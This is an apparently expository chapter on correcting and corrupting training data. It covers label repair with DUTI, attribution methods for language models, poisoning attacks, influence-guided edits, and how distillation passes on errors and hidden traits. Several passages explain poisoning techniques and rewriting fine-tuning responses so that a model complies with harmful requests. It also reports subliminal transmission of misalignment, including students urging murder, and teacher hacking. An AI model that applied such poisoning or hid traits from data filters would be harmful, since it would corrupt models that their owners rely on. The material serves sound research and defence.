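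In the last test, points followed a sine curve except on one peak, where the experimenters had flipped 24 of them from positive to negative. The three trusted points all lay near one side of that peak. The top 25 points flagged by the influence function, and by the nearest-item rule, were all close to the trusted ones and missed half the errors. DUTI flagged points across the whole peak, and its suggested labels closely followed the original curve, although the student was not designed to fit sine curves. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the requirement that the student's predictions agree with the new labels, which spreads a correction smoothly to neighbouring points. This spreading could do harm where the correct labels change abruptly.

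### False alarms and missed errors

Trusted items can be correct and still fail to reveal errors in the training data. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with an invented data set about graduates of Hogwarts, the school in the Harry Potter books. The Ministry of Magic should hire anyone with enough education, but it has turned down well-educated graduates from non-magical families. Two trusted cases near the disputed region are enough for DUTI to find the wrong decisions. If both trusted cases had instead been graduates of pure magical descent, one well educated and hired and the other uneducated and rejected, the biased student would have predicted both correctly, and DUTI would have had no evidence of a problem.

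DUTI can also flag labels that are correct. This happens when the student gets a trusted item wrong for a reason other than bad training labels. The student may be too simple for the task, such as a model that can only draw a straight boundary when the true one is curved. The trusted items may lie in a region with too little training data for reliable predictions. Or a student that is too flexible may have fitted random noise near the boundary. If the expert finds no real errors among the flagged labels, Zhang and colleagues advise looking for one of these other causes. Changing the labels automatically would hide the real problem, because the student would then get the trusted items right.

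A malware screen may well face all of these conditions at once, since new kinds of malware appear where the firm has few examples. The trusted items also have to be right. The team gave every trusted item a confidence of 100 in its experiments, so a false one would have pulled the surrounding labels towards it.

### Larger data sets

DUTI has to retrain the student at every step, and a single step on a large data set could take minutes. In 2018 it could handle a few thousand training items. *Interactive Correction of Mislabeled Training Data*, by Xiang, Ye and colleagues, estimated that one of DUTI's matrix calculations would take more than 100 hours for 10,000 images in ten classes. They replaced the student with a simpler one, compressed the description of each image, and adjusted labels in groups. Their tool, DataDebugger, can process tens of thousands of items, although a correction still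 takes several minutes when there are more than 10,000.

They tested the method on 10,000 pictures of digits, with 300 trusted items and different proportions of wrong labels.

| Labels wrong at the start | Labels the algorithm changed | Changes that gave the right label | Changes that gave a wrong label | Accuracy of labels afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 875 | 573 | 35% | 94.9% |
| 20% | 1,749 | 1,389 | 21% | 92.3% |
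| 30% | 2,836 | 2,326 | 18% | 91.3% |
| 40% | 3,914 | 3,132 | 20% | 89.3% |

The labels improved every time, but a change was most likely to be wrong when the data were cleanest. Judging from the accuracy figures, when 10% of labels were wrong at the start, about 110 of the wrong changes replaced correct labels. People with nearly clean data therefore have the most reason to check each suggested change by hand.

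DataDebugger applies its label changes immediately, and the user checks for mistakes afterwards. In a case study, a machine-learning expert used it on 37,497 pictures of clothes. Their labels came from online sellers' descriptions, and only 61.7% were correct. The expert checked 100 trusted items, and the algorithm then changed 7,961 other labels. It wrongly relabeled a cluster of jackets as down coats, in a region that contained no trusted items, so the expert added some there and ran the correction again. After four rounds and 306 trusted items, 75.0% of the labels were correct, compared with 72.4% when a program chose the same number of trusted items.

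### Tracing a language model's errors

A language model may train on billions of words, and its training loss doesn't have the simple bowl shape that DUTI requires. Researchers have mostly turned to data attribution, which scores training examples by how much they contributed to a particular output. Influence functions are a common method, but they also assume that training has reached a true minimum, which is rare in neural networks. Computing *H* exactly is infeasible for a large model, so every practical method approximates it.

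Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether the examples that attribution methods score highly actually taught the model something. They trained versions of GPT-2 on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or fragments of words), then trained them again without any sentence containing a certain grammatical pattern or fact. If only the model trained on all the data learned the pattern or fact, the removed sentences were probably responsible, and a good attribution method should rank them highly.

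Success depended heavily on what the model had learned. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-scoring examples contained the right pattern. For reflexive pronouns such as "himself", the best figure was 30%, while an ordinary keyword search got 100%. For facts, at most 35% of the top ten mentioned both things the fact connects, though many of the others were related, for instance by naming Paris but not France. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that influence functions can lead to unwarranted blame and the removal of harmless data. Facts were among the hardest things to trace, so an owner looking for the source of a false one should be especially careful.

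In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a language model invented facts, so they knew exactly which documents contained each one. TRAK, a fast attribution method, found about 90% of the right documents when each fact appeared in a single document, but less than 10% when each appeared in 50 differently worded documents. EK-FAC, which approximates the curvature more carefully, fell from 70% to 45%. An error that a teacher repeats in many forms may therefore be harder to trace than one it makes once. Adding irrelevant documents phrased like the test question also reduced TRAK's success almost to zero.

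Yu and colleagues found that the useful evidence was in a few tokens of each document, and that averaging over the whole document obscured it. The usual cross-entropy loss made this worse because its gradient contains the factor 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the student gives to the correct token. The gradient is therefore close to zero for facts the student has learned well. The researchers switched to a loss without that factor and counted only the highest-scoring tokens, which raised the share of correct documents found by an average of 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

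They also tested the new loss on an older benchmark by deleting the highest-scoring documents and retraining the model. When TRAK used the new loss, the model's accuracy on the facts in question fell by 40%, compared with 8% under the old loss, so TRAK was now selecting documents that had mattered much more.

The metagradients of the previous section can also measure influence. Because they cover the whole training run, they don't have to assume that training has reached a minimum. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) tested them on a 92-million-parameter model fine-tuned on 2,048 short texts, by removing random sets of examples, retraining, and comparing the actual effects with the predicted ones. The rank correlation was 0.995, where 1 means the order was predicted perfectly.

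This accuracy requires about as much computation for each prediction as the training itself. Chen and colleagues reduced the computation by combining several predictions in each calculation, but the correlation fell to 0.55 when they used 100 calculations for 500 predictions. An owner could reasonably use the exact method to investigate one suspicious answer from a small model, but not to check everything a large model might output.

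A second attribution method is of limited use as a cross-check. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared twelve methods on seven language models. Methods based on gradients, the model's internal states, text similarity and shared words ranked the same training data very differently. These methods measure different things, so two can disagree without either being wrong. To confirm that an example caused an error, an owner has to change the example and retrain the student.

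### Removing examples or rewriting them

A teacher can delete a faulty example or, as DUTI does, keep it and correct its label. Recent work on language models suggests that correction can be much more effective. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) aimed to increase how often four language models responded that a question had no reliable answer. They used influence functions to select 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples, then tried deleting them, counting them twice, or keeping the questions but rewriting the responses.

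Deleting and double-counting examples had weak, inconsistent effects, and sometimes moved the model in the wrong direction. Rewriting the responses as admissions of ignorance worked in all four models. The largest model, with 7 billion parameters, declined to answer 47% of the unanswerable questions before the rewriting and 63% after. Rewriting randomly chosen examples instead raised the rate to only 50%. Rewriting probably works better than deletion because deleting an example leaves thousands of similar ones in the data, while rewriting it trains the model to respond in the opposite way to the same prompt.

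Rewriting responses can make a student's refusals less accurate. When the 7-billion-parameter model declined to answer, the share of cases in which it was right to do so fell from 77% to 68%. The experimenters also rewrote responses whether or not they contained an error, including some from examples that the influence function had classed as helpful, so their result is evidence about how to change a student's behaviour and only indirect evidence about how to repair mistakes.

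In a second experiment, Luo and colleagues tried to make the same model refuse harmful requests more often. Rewriting the selected responses raised the model's score on one safety test from 0.79 to 0.88, while rewriting random ones made no real difference. But its score on a test for needless refusals fell from 0.52 to 0.25. When they rewrote the selected responses to encourage the model to comply, the safety score fell to 0.33. Rewriting random responses this way lowered it almost as far, to 0.35.

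## How does the same procedure serve an attack?

DUTI looks for the smallest change to a training set that makes the student answer the trusted items correctly. If an attacker supplies wrong answers as the goal, the same search finds the smallest change that makes the student give them. Mei and Zhu (2015) described this attack in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, three years before DUTI appeared.

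The attacker starts from the original data *D*₀ and looks for changed data *D* that solve this problem:

minimise over D: R(θ̂) + E(D, D₀)

subject to: θ̂ = the parameters the student learns from D.

The attacker's risk, *R*, corresponds to the teaching risk. The attacker's effort, *E*, measures how much the data have changed and corresponds to the teaching cost.

### Repair and attack, term by term

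| Part of the problem | Repair with DUTI | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Goal for the trained student | Give the answers that the owner has verified | Match a model, or meet a condition, that the attacker has chosen |
| Cost | The total change to the labels | The total change to the labels or inputs |
| Reason for keeping the change small | Most labels are probably right | Large changes attract attention |
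| Constraint | The student trains on the changed data | The student trains on the changed data |
| Agreement between the student and its new labels | Part of the goal | Optional |
| What happens to the result | An expert checks each suggested change | The changed data go straight into training |

Both methods also turn the bilevel problem into a single calculation in the same way, so both need a student whose training loss has a single lowest point.

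Only DUTI has the agreement condition, but the condition does not protect against misuse. An attacker could add it too, and might want to, because labels that match the student's predictions look less odd. The expert does protect against misuse but is not part of the optimisation, so an owner who applies the suggested changes automatically has only the goal as protection.

### What counts as a small change

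The choice of cost function greatly changes what an attack looks like. Mei and Zhu illustrate this with records of how many days Lake Mendota, in Wisconsin, was frozen each year from 1900 to 2000. A straight line fitted to the 101 records falls by 0.1 days a year, which indicates warming. Their imaginary attacker wants to hide the trend by changing the records until the line is flat.

If the attacker's effort is the sum of the squared changes, the best attack alters almost every record by a little. For a slope of exactly −0.1, the formula lowers the record for 1900 by 5 days, raises the one for 2000 by 5, and changes those in between in proportion. If the effort is the sum of the absolute changes, the best attack raises only the record for 2000, by about 170 days. Both attacks make the fitted line flat.

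An owner looking for outliers would immediately find an extra 170 days of ice in a single winter. The other attack shifts a hundred records slightly, so no single record looks wrong, and the owner would probably need a second copy of the records to discover it. DUTI is poorly suited to undoing this second attack because it penalises absolute changes.

In two further experiments the attacker could change the inputs but not the labels. One used 1,600 wines, each with 11 measurements and a label for good or poor quality, and the attacker wanted a classifier to rely only on alcohol. The optimised attack needed an effort of 370. A simpler method, which changed each wine's measurements separately until the alcohol-only classifier would classify it correctly with some margin, needed 515.

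The other experiment used 4,601 emails, and the attacker wanted a spam filter to ignore the word "credit", which had been a useful sign of spam. Setting the count for that word to zero in every email is an obvious way to do this, and takes an effort of 390. The optimised attack took 232. It lowered the count in spam and raised it in legitimate mail until the word no longer helped to tell them apart. Effort is on a different scale here from the wine experiment, so the figures can be compared only within each experiment.

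The owner of a spam filter might want this same result. If the filter kept blocking genuine letters from banks, the owner could reasonably correct it by making it ignore "credit", using the same target and calculation.

Mei and Zhu suggest that defenders could also run the calculation to predict which data an attacker would change, then send those data to human analysts. In the lake example, when effort is measured by absolute changes, the analysts should look at the most extreme years. The prediction is only as good as the defender's guess about the attacker's goal and measure of effort. Mei and Zhu also assume the attacker knows the student's learning algorithm completely, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption.

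### Who controls the trusted value?

A false goal can also enter through the repair program. Suppose a student predicts the mean of its training labels. The labels are 1, 1, 1 and 5, so it predicts 2. The correct value is 1, and the 5 is a mistake. A simplified repair program finds the smallest total change to the labels that makes the student predict a trusted value. When several changes are equally small, it picks the one that minimizes the sum of squared differences between the changed labels and the student's prediction.

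If the trusted value is 1, the labels must add up to 4 instead of 8, so the total change must be at least 4. The program could take this amount from any of the labels, but taking it all from the 5 leaves four labels of 1, which fit the prediction perfectly. The program therefore changes only the mistaken label.

Suppose someone replaces the trusted value with 3. The labels must now add up to 12, and the smallest total change is again 4. Raising the 5 would move it further from the prediction, so the program divides the increase equally among the three correct labels, which raises each to 7/3 and leaves the mistaken 5 unchanged.

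| Trusted value | Labels afterwards | Total change | Largest single change | Sum of squared differences from the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (true) | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 (false) | 1, 1, 1, 5 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| 3 (false) | 7/3, 7/3, 7/3, 5 | 4 | 4/3 | 5.3 |

The size of the change doesn't reveal the corruption, because the total is the same for the true value and for the false value of 3, and the individual changes are smaller in the corrupting case. The fit doesn't reveal it either, because even the corrupted labels agree with the student better than the original labels did, which had a squared difference of 12. The false value of 2 instead causes harm by leaving the student's mistake in place. The student already predicts 2, so the program has nothing to correct.

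Zhang and colleagues start from a conceptual version of DUTI that is stricter than this program, because it requires the student's predictions to match every new label exactly. Given the false value of 3, it would set all four labels to 3, which would reduce the original mistake but leave every label wrong.

Whoever controls the trusted items therefore controls the outcome, unless somebody checks the changes independently. An expert who could establish that the first three labels were correct would reject the suggested 7/3, but one who had also come to believe that the answer was 3 would think the change moved three low labels closer to the correct answer. Because the trusted set is small, its owner can guard it carefully and keep it from the teacher, but an attacker may need to falsify only one or two items.

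### One algorithm run both ways

Wu and colleagues measured how much data their algorithm needed to improve predictions and how much it needed to tamper with them. Their students learn from discrete features, which are either present or absent, such as a diagnosis in a patient's record. A teacher can't adjust such a feature slightly, as it could adjust a pixel.

The teacher adds altered copies of existing training examples, and may change only a limited number of features in each copy. It chooses them to solve

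minimise over P: L(T, θ̂)

subject to: θ̂ = the parameters the student learns from the clean data together with P.

*P* is the set of altered copies, *T* is a list of target inputs with their intended answers, and *L* is the student's loss on *T*. The teacher lists correct answers in *T* to improve the student, or wrong ones to tamper with it.

In each round, the algorithm finds the training examples most similar to the targets, makes altered copies of them, adds the copies to the training data and retrains the student. It stops when the student gives the desired answers. The step size is the number of copies it adds in each round.

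Wu and colleagues compared two scores for choosing the alterations. The distance score favours copies for which the student's prediction is close to its prediction for the target. The alignment score favours copies that move the student's parameters in the same direction as training on the target with the wanted answer would, while limiting how far each copy departs from its original.

The experiments tested improvement on two data sets, MALWARE and IPS (short for intrusion prevention system), and tested tampering on those two and a set of electronic health records. The IPS results allow the closest comparison between the two because some step sizes match. The percentages give the added examples as a share of the data set.

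| Score | Step size | Added to improve | Added to tamper | Rounds to improve | Rounds to tamper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 40 | 7.58% | 8.47% | 7.2 | 9.8 |
| Distance | 50 | 9.47% | 9.27% | 7.2 | 8.0 |
| Alignment | 40 | 6.53% | 8.15% | 6.2 | 9.1 |
| Alignment | 50 | 7.11% | 8.43% | 5.4 | 7.3 |

Improvement took fewer rounds in all four comparisons and less data in three. In the fourth, it took fewer rounds but a larger percentage of the data, even though each round adds the same number of examples. The two percentages were therefore probably not shares of exactly the same total, so small differences between them mean little.

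The tasks also differed in difficulty. In the improvement runs, the algorithm had to correct a whole group of misclassified inputs before it could stop, while in the tampering runs it had to change only one prediction. Wu and colleagues therefore consider improvement the harder task, so it is surprising that it took fewer rounds. This may have happened because the correct examples already in the training data were pulling the student towards the right answers, but there are too few results to settle this.

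The apparent gap between improvement and tampering is far bigger in the malware results, but the step sizes also differed. Improvement added between 0.13% and 0.36% to the data with step sizes of 10 and 20, whereas tampering added between 5.72% and 22.28% with step sizes of 100, 200 and 400. At a step size of 100, one round adds about 0.5%, more than any improvement run added in total. The larger totals therefore can't show that a malware classifier is harder to corrupt than to correct. The difference between groups and single targets applies here too.

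Taking smaller steps reduced the amount of data the teacher needed, both to improve the student and to tamper with it. Using the alignment score did too, but it took more computing time. Wu and colleagues also adapted two methods that other researchers had designed for poisoning image classifiers, and used them to correct errors. With enough added data, these methods did about as well as the new algorithm with the distance score.

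In both tasks, success was the share of target inputs that received the wanted answer. This measures tampering reasonably well, but it is an incomplete measure of improvement because a student can give the right answers to a few chosen inputs and get worse on others.

The algorithm requires knowledge of the training data and the student's design, as well as gradients from the student itself. The student's owner can give all of this to an invited expert, while a saboteur has to obtain it or work with an imitation of the student.

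### Raising or lowering overall accuracy

In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) used metagradient descent both to improve and to degrade a model's overall performance. The method uses the metagradient to adjust the training data toward the chosen goal, then retrains the model and repeats the calculation.

The data-selection problem was to choose how many times each example should appear in the training set (zero leaves it out) to minimise the loss on a target task. The poisoning problem was to replace a fixed number of examples to maximise the expected loss on new examples. In both problems, the loss is measured after the student trains on the resulting data.

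Two obstacles had kept earlier researchers from doing this with large models. The first was that the calculation works backwards through every step of training, and storing the model's state at each step takes too much memory. The new algorithm, REPLAY, stores a few of these states and reruns parts of the training to recover the rest. The second was that in ordinary training a small change in the data can make the final result change erratically, so the metagradient poorly predicts the effect of a larger change. Engstrom and colleagues adjusted the training procedure to respond more smoothly, for instance by using wider networks, though the adjustments slightly reduced accuracy.

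They tested data selection in DataComp, a competition in which entrants train the same kind of image-and-text model on examples they choose from a common pool of internet data. In the competition's small version, their method beat the previous leader by about as much as that leader had beaten a random choice of data. They also selected fine-tuning data for Gemma-2B, a small language model, from 270,679 examples. The model's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 42.5% after training on the selected data, compared with 41.2% after training on all of it. On BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, its accuracy was 36.7%, compared with 35.2%.

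The selection also showed signs of overfitting, since the program adjusted hundreds of thousands of counts to fit a handful of target examples. These examples served much like trusted items, and a false or unrepresentative one could have misdirected the selection.

The poisoning test used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Changing 1,000 of the 40,000 training images, or 2.5%, reduced the classifier's accuracy on new images from 92% to 78%. The best earlier method reduced it by less than one percentage point under the same conditions. For comparison, a single-layer network trained on the unaltered images reaches 83%. An attacker would not normally control the training procedure, so the experimenters also tested the poisoned images in an ordinary training run, without the adjustments for smoothness. Accuracy still fell from 92.8% to 82.6%.

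The difference between a 14-point loss and a 1.5-point gain doesn't establish that this method is better at harming students than at helping them, because the models and tasks were different. The poisoner could rewrite images and labels, whereas the selector could only choose among existing examples. A classifier that is already 92% accurate also has much more room to get worse than to improve. The poisoner didn't need to be subtle, either. The budget limited how many images it could change but hardly limited how much it could change each one, and any owner who tested the classifier would notice the drop.

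### Editing examples with influence functions

Influence functions can guide much less conspicuous edits. Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *Infusion*, used a related formula that estimates the effect of editing a training example instead of counting it for more or less:

Δθ̂ ≈ −(1/n) H⁻¹ [∇_z ∇_θ L(z, θ̂)] δ.

Here δ is a small edit to the example *z*, and *n* is the number of training examples. The expression in square brackets describes how editing the example changes the direction in which it pulls the student's parameters. The remaining steps, from a pull on the parameters to a change in a prediction, are the same as in an ordinary influence function. The program, also called Infusion, then searches for edits that maximize the probability of a chosen answer.

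Koh and Liang had already tried this in 2017 on a classifier that distinguished dogs from fish. According to Rosser and colleagues, Koh and Liang changed 77% of the targeted predictions by editing just two training images for each, though they retrained only part of the network. Infusion uses a faster approximation of *H* and edits more examples, so it can work with larger students.

The main experiment used 45,000 training images from CIFAR-10. For each of 200 test images, the experimenters targeted each of the ten classes in turn. They subtly edited the pixels of 100 influential training images, 0.2% of the total, and repeated the last of ten passes through the data. The probability of the target class rose in all 2,000 runs, by an average of 23 percentage points. The target class was the student's top prediction in 37% of runs, up from 10% before the edits.

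The starting figure of 10% follows from the design, because the student's original answer for each image was one of the ten classes. In the other 1,800 runs, the wanted answer became the first choice 547 times, or about 30% of the time. The ten classes always included the correct one, so if the student had misclassified a test image, one of the ten runs was in effect a repair, which the program treated like any other run.

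Random edits of the same size had almost no effect, so the effect of Infusion's edits depended on how they were calculated. Infusion also did better than replacing one influential training image with a falsely labelled copy of the test image. Replacing 100 images with such copies was generally more effective than Infusion, but anyone looking at the copies could see that the labels were false.

The effect weakened when the student repeated more of its training, and edits designed for one type of network worked only weakly and inconsistently on another. An attacker who must guess the student's design and can't control how long it trains should expect a much weaker effect than the main result.

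Language models were harder to change. Rosser and colleagues trained a model with 8 million parameters on short children's stories, then edited 100 stories to make the name of one animal more likely where another belonged, such as "cat" in place of "bee". They replaced about a tenth of the words or word fragments in each story. The target animal's probability rose more than other animals' did, but it overtook the correct animal's in only about 0.1% of the places tested. In one story, the edits removed "cat" and inserted "bee" and "hive", so a reader would have struggled to guess the goal.

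A separate test used a small student model that encrypts text by shifting each letter a fixed number of places through the alphabet. Infusion could raise the probability of a wrong shift, but not enough to overcome the student's confidence in the right one. It worked best when it strengthened a tendency the student already had. Rosser and colleagues conclude that there is no good evidence their current attacks would survive the full training of a language model.

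More obvious edits, such as the rewritten responses of Luo and colleagues, can have a much larger effect. On HarmBench, a safety test where higher is better, their 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.841 with the original responses. Rewriting the examples with the highest influence scores as refusals raised this to 0.859, and rewriting them to comply lowered it to 0.416. Rewriting randomly chosen examples in the same two ways gave 0.844 and 0.631. Choosing examples by influence therefore roughly doubled the drop in score on this test, although it made almost no difference on the safety test described earlier.

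An inspector has a better chance of finding these edits, because a response that helps with a harmful request is obvious to anyone who reads it. If 2.5% of the examples have rewritten responses, a random sample of 100 has about a 92% chance of including at least one of them.

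## What does distillation pass on besides the lesson?

Distillation can change a student in ways that can't be detected from any single response, because the student learns to match the overall pattern of the teacher's outputs. That pattern includes the teacher's uncertainty and mistakes, and sometimes traces of traits unrelated to the task.

### What soft labels add

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, use the standard distillation loss, which can be written as

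L = (1 − α) H(y, p_S) + α KL(p_T, p_S).

Here *y* is the true label, and *p_S* and *p_T* are the probabilities the student and teacher assign to the possible classes. *H* is the cross-entropy loss from the first section. *KL*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero when they are equal. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the teacher counts relative to the true label.

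At each step, training changes the student's score for class *k* in proportion to

(1 − α) y(k) + α p_T(k) − p_S(k).

The first two terms form a blend of the true label and the teacher's probabilities, and training moves the student towards that blend.

Suppose a student model classifies programs as adware (which displays unwanted advertisements), spyware or clean software. For one adware file, it gives each class a probability of one third. The table compares training on the true label alone (α = 0) with training on an invented teacher's soft label alone (α = 1).

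| | Adware | Spyware | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Teacher's soft label | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Push from the hard label | +0.67 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Push from the soft label | +0.37 | −0.08 | −0.28 |

The hard label lowers the student's probabilities for spyware and clean equally, while the soft label lowers spyware much less than clean. The soft label therefore also teaches the student that this file looks more like spyware than like clean software. Learning this from hard labels would take many similar files.

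In an early experiment that Cloud and colleagues mention, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues trained a student on a teacher's outputs for every handwritten digit except 3. The student could still recognise 3s accurately, presumably because the teacher's outputs for the other digits conveyed how much each one resembled a 3.

A language model solves a similar classification problem at every step, with the possible next tokens as its classes. Often the student has only the teacher's text and not its probabilities. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) gives the loss for that case:

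L = −Σᵢ Σₜ log P_S(token *t* of response *i* | question *i* and the earlier tokens).

Each token then acts as a hard label. But if a teacher would choose a certain word 70% of the time, about 70% of a large sample will contain it, so enough text also conveys the teacher's probabilities.

Mason-Williams and colleagues measured how much a teacher's probabilities help by training ResNet-18, a small image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It classified 68.0% of test photographs correctly without a teacher and 70.3% when it also learned from a larger classifier with α = 0.9. When the researchers replaced the teacher's probabilities with equal probabilities for every class, the best result was 68.4%, so most of the gain came from information specific to the teacher.

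The result was different on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of the same collection, where the best distilled student reached 50.4% and the best student trained with equal probabilities reached 51.2%. Equal probabilities contain no information about a picture, but they keep a student from becoming too certain, which can help by itself. Even in the successful ImageNet test, the student's cross-entropy loss on the true labels rose from 1.31 to 1.83, so an owner who relies on the student's probabilities, and not just its top answer, may be worse off.

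### The same loss copies mistakes

The loss doesn't distinguish a teacher's useful uncertainty from its errors. Suppose the file is adware, but the teacher assigns probabilities of 0.20 to adware, 0.05 to spyware and 0.75 to clean. With α = 0.5, the blended target is 0.60 for adware and 0.375 for clean. A student that matches this target still answers correctly, though it has learned part of the teacher's error. With α = 0.9, the target is 0.28 for adware and 0.675 for clean, so the student repeats the teacher's wrong answer. The student's answer switches from adware to clean at an α of about 0.65.

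Mason-Williams and colleagues planted an error to see whether a student would copy it. They changed every "the" to "tha" in a Shakespeare text and trained a small language model on the result. This model then taught students that also learned from the normal text. The table gives the average number of times students completed "th" as "tha" or "the" in a test.

| Weight on the teacher (α) | "tha" | "the" |
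|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 106 | 665 |
| 0.1 | 106 | 676 |
| 0.5 | 199 | 583 |
| 0.9 | 436 | 344 |
| The teacher itself | 454 | 285 |

The 106 cases without a teacher probably come from ordinary words such as "that". At α = 0.1 the planted error had no measurable effect, and at α = 0.9 the student made the error almost as often as the teacher did. Students trained on equal probabilities instead of the teacher's never averaged more than 127.

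Students copy ordinary mistakes too. When the researchers distilled an untampered Shakespeare model, the student's agreement with the teacher rose by up to 10 percentage points where the teacher was wrong, and by just over 2 where it was right. They found the same imbalance with images and sound whenever a student had clearly moved closer to its teacher. Part of this imbalance is expected, because a student that learns from true labels already agrees with its teacher in most places where the teacher is right, leaving less room for agreement to grow.

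In the Shakespeare test, the student's overall accuracy rose from 57.4% to 58.3% at α = 0.5, even as the student made more of the same mistakes as the teacher.

Raising the temperature, a setting that flattens both models' probabilities before the loss compares them, reduced how much a smaller student picked up from the teacher's errors, but also how much it picked up from the teacher's correct answers. Going from 1 to 4 cut the largest increase in agreement on the teacher's errors from 6.3 points to 2.2, and the largest increase on its correct answers from 1.9 points to 0.1.

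Large language models can also be unreliable judges of whole chains of reasoning. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) compared reasoning that ended in right and wrong answers to the same questions. On some tasks, the teacher gave the reasoning that ended in a wrong answer a higher probability more than half the time. Doubling the size of the teacher lowered that rate by only a few percentage points.

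### Teacher hacking

A student can also get worse by continuing to imitate its teacher more closely after this has stopped helping. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) call this teacher hacking in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*. They define it as the student continuing to get closer to the teacher during training while getting further from the truth. The name refers to reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well on an imperfect measure of what its developers want.

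Nobody can normally measure how far a language model is from the truth, so the experiment used a third model, the oracle, as a stand-in for the truth. The oracle had 3 billion parameters, and its responses counted as correct by definition. A teacher with 800 million parameters and a student with 250 million first trained on a limited number of the oracle's responses. The student then learned to summarise news articles by imitating the teacher's probabilities over 50 passes through a fixed set of 200,000 teacher-written responses.

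The student at first moved closer to both the teacher and the oracle, but later it kept approaching the teacher while moving away from the oracle. It came closer to the teacher even on prompts it had never seen, so it had learned the teacher's imperfections as general behavior. This differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a student does well only on its training examples.

Generating fresh responses for every pass prevented the problem, whether the teacher or the student wrote them. Limiting training to one to three passes also worked. If the number of responses is fixed, Tiapkin and colleagues recommend spreading them over many prompts. An owner has no oracle, but can still look for a warning sign in the student's distance from the teacher. On a graph with logarithmic axes, that distance fell along a straight line in healthy training and left the line in the runs with teacher hacking.

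Letting the student write the responses, which is called on-policy distillation, has its own weakness. The teacher scores each token based on what the student has written so far. *Mismatch Matters* (2026) describes students that began repeating themselves. After several repetitions of a phrase, the teacher also predicts that the phrase will come again, so the measured gap between the models shrinks even though the response is worthless. Sixteen repetitions made the gap 63 times smaller. During training, the share of repetitive outputs rose from 16.8% to 48%.

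*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found a related failure, in which a teacher gave high scores to a few faulty responses and training made such responses common. With another pair of models, the teacher's scores rose with correctness. An owner could check for this failure before training by looking at which of the student's existing responses the teacher scores highest.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

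A repeated phrase or a "tha" is visible in the text, but in subliminal learning, a student acquires a teacher's trait from data that have no visible connection to that trait.

Cloud and colleagues used the same plan for all their language-model experiments. They gave a copy of a model a trait, either through a standing instruction or through fine-tuning. This teacher then produced data on an unrelated task. The researchers removed anything connected with the trait from the data and fine-tuned another copy of the original model on the rest.

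In the best-known experiment, the teacher was GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, told that it loved owls and thought about them all the time. It continued number lists from their beginnings. A filter kept only answers in the required format of digits, spaces and simple punctuation, which removed 23% to 38% of each teacher's answers. The student trained on 10,000 of the remaining answers, going through them ten times. The researchers then asked the student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings.

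For the code experiment, the researchers had similar teachers complete short Python programs, telling them to write no comments and use plain variable names. The researchers deleted every program that contained the name of the favoured animal or tree. They then asked GPT-4.1 to look for subtle references and deleted less than 1% more as a result.

The misaligned teacher was a copy of the larger model GPT-4.1 that had learned to write insecure code and become broadly harmful as a result. It wrote lists of numbers, and the researchers removed any list containing one of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. It also wrote step-by-step solutions to school mathematics problems. The researchers discarded solutions that had wrong answers or that GPT-4.1 flagged as showing any sign of misalignment. These filters removed 56% of the solutions.

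| Data | Trait | Examples per student | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists | Favourite animal or tree | 10,000 | "Owl" rose from 12% to over 60% of answers, and all ten students moved towards their teachers |
| Python code | Favourite animal or tree | 10,814 | All students moved towards their teachers |
| Number lists | Misalignment | 10,000 | Nearly 10% of answers misaligned |
| Mathematics solutions | Misalignment | At least 9,840 | About 8% of answers misaligned |

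The misalignment tests used harmless prompts, such as a remark about being bored. Some of the students' answers recommended murder or endorsed the elimination of humanity, though nothing in their training data resembled this. The researchers added endings to the prompts that made them look more like the training data, which increased the effect. The rates of 8% and 10% therefore depend partly on how the prompts were worded.

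Several controls rule out simpler explanations. Students trained on numbers from a teacher without an instruction showed no comparable shift, and students trained on numbers from teachers that favoured other animals did not choose owls more often. For misalignment, the control teachers had trained on secure code, or on the same insecure code requested for teaching purposes. Their students gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time.

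Shuffling the numbers greatly weakened the effect, so their order mattered. Putting the same data in a model's prompt instead of training on it had no effect.

The trait also failed to pass between models with different starting weights. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano did not reliably change Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, or the reverse. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass preferences to each other, and an OpenAI developer has said that those two began from the same weights. If the numbers had contained some obscure reference to owls, any capable model should have been able to pick it up. (How well filters and other tests of the data work is a matter for a later section.)

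### A digit classifier that never saw a digit

Cloud and colleagues produced the same effect in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and 50 extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher trained on pictures of digits, using only the ten digit outputs. The student started as a copy of the same untrained network and learned to match only the teacher's extra outputs on pictures of random noise. It could then classify real digits with high accuracy, although it had never seen a digit or a digit label.

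This is possible because all the outputs depend on the same inner layers. When the teacher learned to classify digits, those layers changed, and the extra outputs changed with them. A student with the same starting weights learns to match the teacher's extra outputs by changing its own layers in a similar direction.

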